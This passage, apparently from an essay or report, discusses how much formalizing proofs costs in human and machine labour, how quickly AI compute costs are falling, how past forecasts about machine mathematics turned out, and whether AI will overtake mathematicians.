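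In *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, Bernstein (2025) recorded how long he spent formalizing the theorems in four of his own papers, the first of which was also his first project with proof-checking software. Formalizing took a few weeks per paper, while everything else in the four papers took about a year. He suggested that many authors could already spare the time for this, but estimated that two further papers would need a few months each because the libraries lacked the background theory. He also warned that line counts are a poor guide to the work, since one of his proofs took only weeks despite being 9,951 lines long.

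Machines have since greatly cut the calendar time. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as long to formalize as a textbook page. At that rate, OpenAI's 166-page paper would take 132,800 person-hours, and OpenAI's agents formalized it in 17 hours. Cook concludes that the cost has fallen by four orders of magnitude, but he is comparing person-hours with elapsed hours, during which many agents worked at once. A commenter on his post estimated, without giving a source, that the computing cost $1 million to $2 million. At $50 an hour, the human work would cost $6.6 million, so on these figures the agents were only three to seven times cheaper.

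Kevin Buzzard received £1 million for five years of work on formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem by hand. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he wondered whether Anthropic had spent more on Claude's proof. The estimates above suggest that it spent somewhat less, but on a narrower project. Unlike Claude's code, Buzzard's grant also covers contributing number theory to Mathlib and writing a document that lets people explore a modern version of the proof.

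Individuals can already carry out smaller projects. In three days, Anthropic staff used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes.

The 2005 rate can also give a very large number for the Riemann hypothesis. At one week per page and 50 weeks a year, formalizing the 250,000 pages that Alpöge first claimed for Claude's written version would take 5,000 person-years. This greatly overstates what people would have had to do, for several reasons:

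- The real length, about 60,000 pages, brings the figure down to 1,200 person-years.
- People would simplify the argument before formalizing it. Liu's complete written proof has nearly 700 pages, which would take 14 person-years at the same rate, or 280 if each page took 20 times as long.
- Much of Claude's text spells out trivial facts, which are quicker to formalize than a typical textbook page.
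- The rate is 21 years old, and libraries and tactics have improved.

The same theorem can therefore take anywhere from 14 to 5,000 person-years to formalize, depending mainly on the text one starts from. Starting from a better proof can save more labour than finding a faster way to formalize a bad one.

Some of the labour has moved from writing proofs to reading them. The Next Web reports that Mathlib has about 3,000 open proposals for additions, and that its maintainers don't currently accept AI reviews. None of the 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem can enter the library as they stand. This hardly matters for a theorem that nobody needs to build on, but human reviewing is now the main limit on the growth of a library that people and machines will use for decades.

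### How fast the cost is falling

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the cost of solving a problem fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics competition problems and 3.2-fold on another.

If the cost of solving problems in the Erdős benchmark fell 13-fold a year, a solution that cost $10,000 in 2026 would cost about $770 in 2027 and $59 in 2028. If it fell 3.2-fold a year, the solution would still cost about $1,000 in 2028. Both projections depend on research problems getting cheaper to solve as quickly as benchmark problems with known answers, which get cheaper partly because later models train on similar problems.

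In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a home computer's graphics card were a year or less behind the leading ones. If that holds, a personal computer could soon do the work that cost $300 with Astra. The laboratories would still be ahead, because their spending has grown as prices have fallen. Anthropic now spends more on computing in a week than the $433 million it spent in all of 2023.

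Cheaper computing helps more when the program guesses well. In the example of a proof with 100 options at each step, a blind search with 13 times as many attempts can handle proofs only about half a step longer. The same increase allows nearly four more steps with a guide that is right half the time, and 24 more with a guide that is right nine times in ten. Faster chips did little for the provers of the twentieth century because those provers guessed badly, and the same improvement in hardware helps a language model far more.

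### How earlier forecasts turned out

Most forecasts about machine mathematics have missed badly, first by being too optimistic and recently by being too cautious.

| Forecast | Made | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will prove an important new theorem within ten years (Simon and Newell) | 1958 | EQP solved the Robbins problem in 1996, 28 years after the deadline |
| Computers will overtake people at finding proofs within a few decades (Gowers) | 2017 | Within nine years they had settled problems that generations of people could not |
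| An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050 (Tao) | 2026 | Proved in November 2026 |
| The Riemann hypothesis will fall in 2035 (Metaculus) | A week before the proof | Proved in November 2026 |
| A 10% chance that another Millennium problem falls in 2026 (superforecasters) | 2026 | Happened |

As recently as July, the forecast date for the Riemann hypothesis on Metaculus, a website that combines the forecasts of many volunteers, was in the 2040s. Mowshowitz points out that many forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. According to Williams, the superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, gave their 10% estimate to the Forecasting Research Institute after Navier–Stokes was solved.

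A single event cannot refute a 10% forecast, since one in ten such events should happen. But several independent groups made forecasts that were too low, and so did AI models. When somebody asked Claude how likely a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was within 40 days, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Claude also underestimated how fast it would work on Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* records that on the morning of the fifth day the agents planned one to three weeks for the rest of a major step, and they finished it at about 9:40 that evening.

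Within about a week in late November, the market price of a bet that somebody would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. The Riemann proof and the proofs that VP ≠ VNP may justify some of that rise. Mowshowitz thinks the market overreacted but that 5% had been too low. Traders also put the chance of a verified answer by the end of December at 16%, which he considers too high.

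We risk repeating Simon and Newell's mistake. After their program proved dozens of theorems from a famous logic textbook, they expected harder theorems to follow soon, but the combinatorial explosion meant that harder theorems took far more computation. The Riemann hypothesis is much better evidence than a list of textbook exercises, but mathematicians had done far more of the groundwork for it than for P versus NP.

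### Whether the remaining gap will close

Machines are already cheaper and faster than experts at well-defined calculations and formalization. They have also solved some open problems that people could not, but nobody can directly compare the cost with that of human work. People still use less energy and are probably still better at finding new questions and definitions.

Those who expect machines to pull ahead on all of this can point to the price of using them, which falls by a factor of 13 each year, unlike the price of a mathematician's hour. Machines also improve by practising against a checker that can run continuously, and whatever one copy learns in training is available to every copy. Finally, spending more still gets more conjectures solved. The extra attempts by Adamczewski and Bloom more than doubled the number solved, though at ten times the cost of the benchmark run.

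On this view, each of the five conjectures that Astra solved will soon cost a few dollars to a few hundred dollars to solve, and machines will solve many of the other 63 within a year or two, along with some famous problem for which nobody had a promising plan. Machines will also begin to supply definitions and conjectures that mathematicians adopt.

One reason to doubt that bounded computers can match mathematicians is that some true statements have no short proof. This would limit people as well as machines, so it suggests that some questions will stay unsolved however much time and computing power are available, but not that people will keep an advantage. No one can yet tell which open questions are like this. A conjecture that remains unproved after a thousand attempts may have only very long proofs, or a short one that every attempt missed.

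The dependence on human ideas is a more serious reason. If AI systems are mainly good at combining what people have already worked out, they will solve the problems that existing ideas are enough for and then slow down. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom cite, says that finding the right statement of a key lemma is often much harder than proving it. If this view is right, spending ten times as much on the remaining Erdős problems will yield little, successes will cluster in areas with a rich literature, and there will be fewer easy targets unless people keep adding ideas. The 172 failed attempts fit this prediction, but they also fit the view that Astra needs only to be somewhat better.

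Claude's chain of theta lifts counts against the strongest version of the doubt, because it was a new idea that finished a proof. But it used operations that mathematicians had studied for decades. A better test would be an area where machines have to build most of the theory themselves.

People also have an advantage in energy use. The brain runs on 20 watts, so much more efficient hardware is physically possible, even if models become a thousand times cheaper to use. Sceptics can reasonably predict that people will stay ahead per unit of energy on problems that need months of thought. That would matter only if electricity became the main cost of a proof, and at present chips and wages cost much more. Energy per token has also been falling, so the advantage may not last.

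Rerunning the benchmark in late 2027, at the same $300 per attempt, would help decide between these views. The doubts about human ideas will look weak if Astra's successors solve 30 of the 68 conjectures, and strong if they solve seven. By then the proofs of the first five will be in the models' training data, so a fair comparison should leave those five out. Bloom's choice of problems also affects the result. Seven of them are about Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers such as 1, 2, 5, 7 in which no two pairs have the same sum, and one new idea might settle several of these problems at once.
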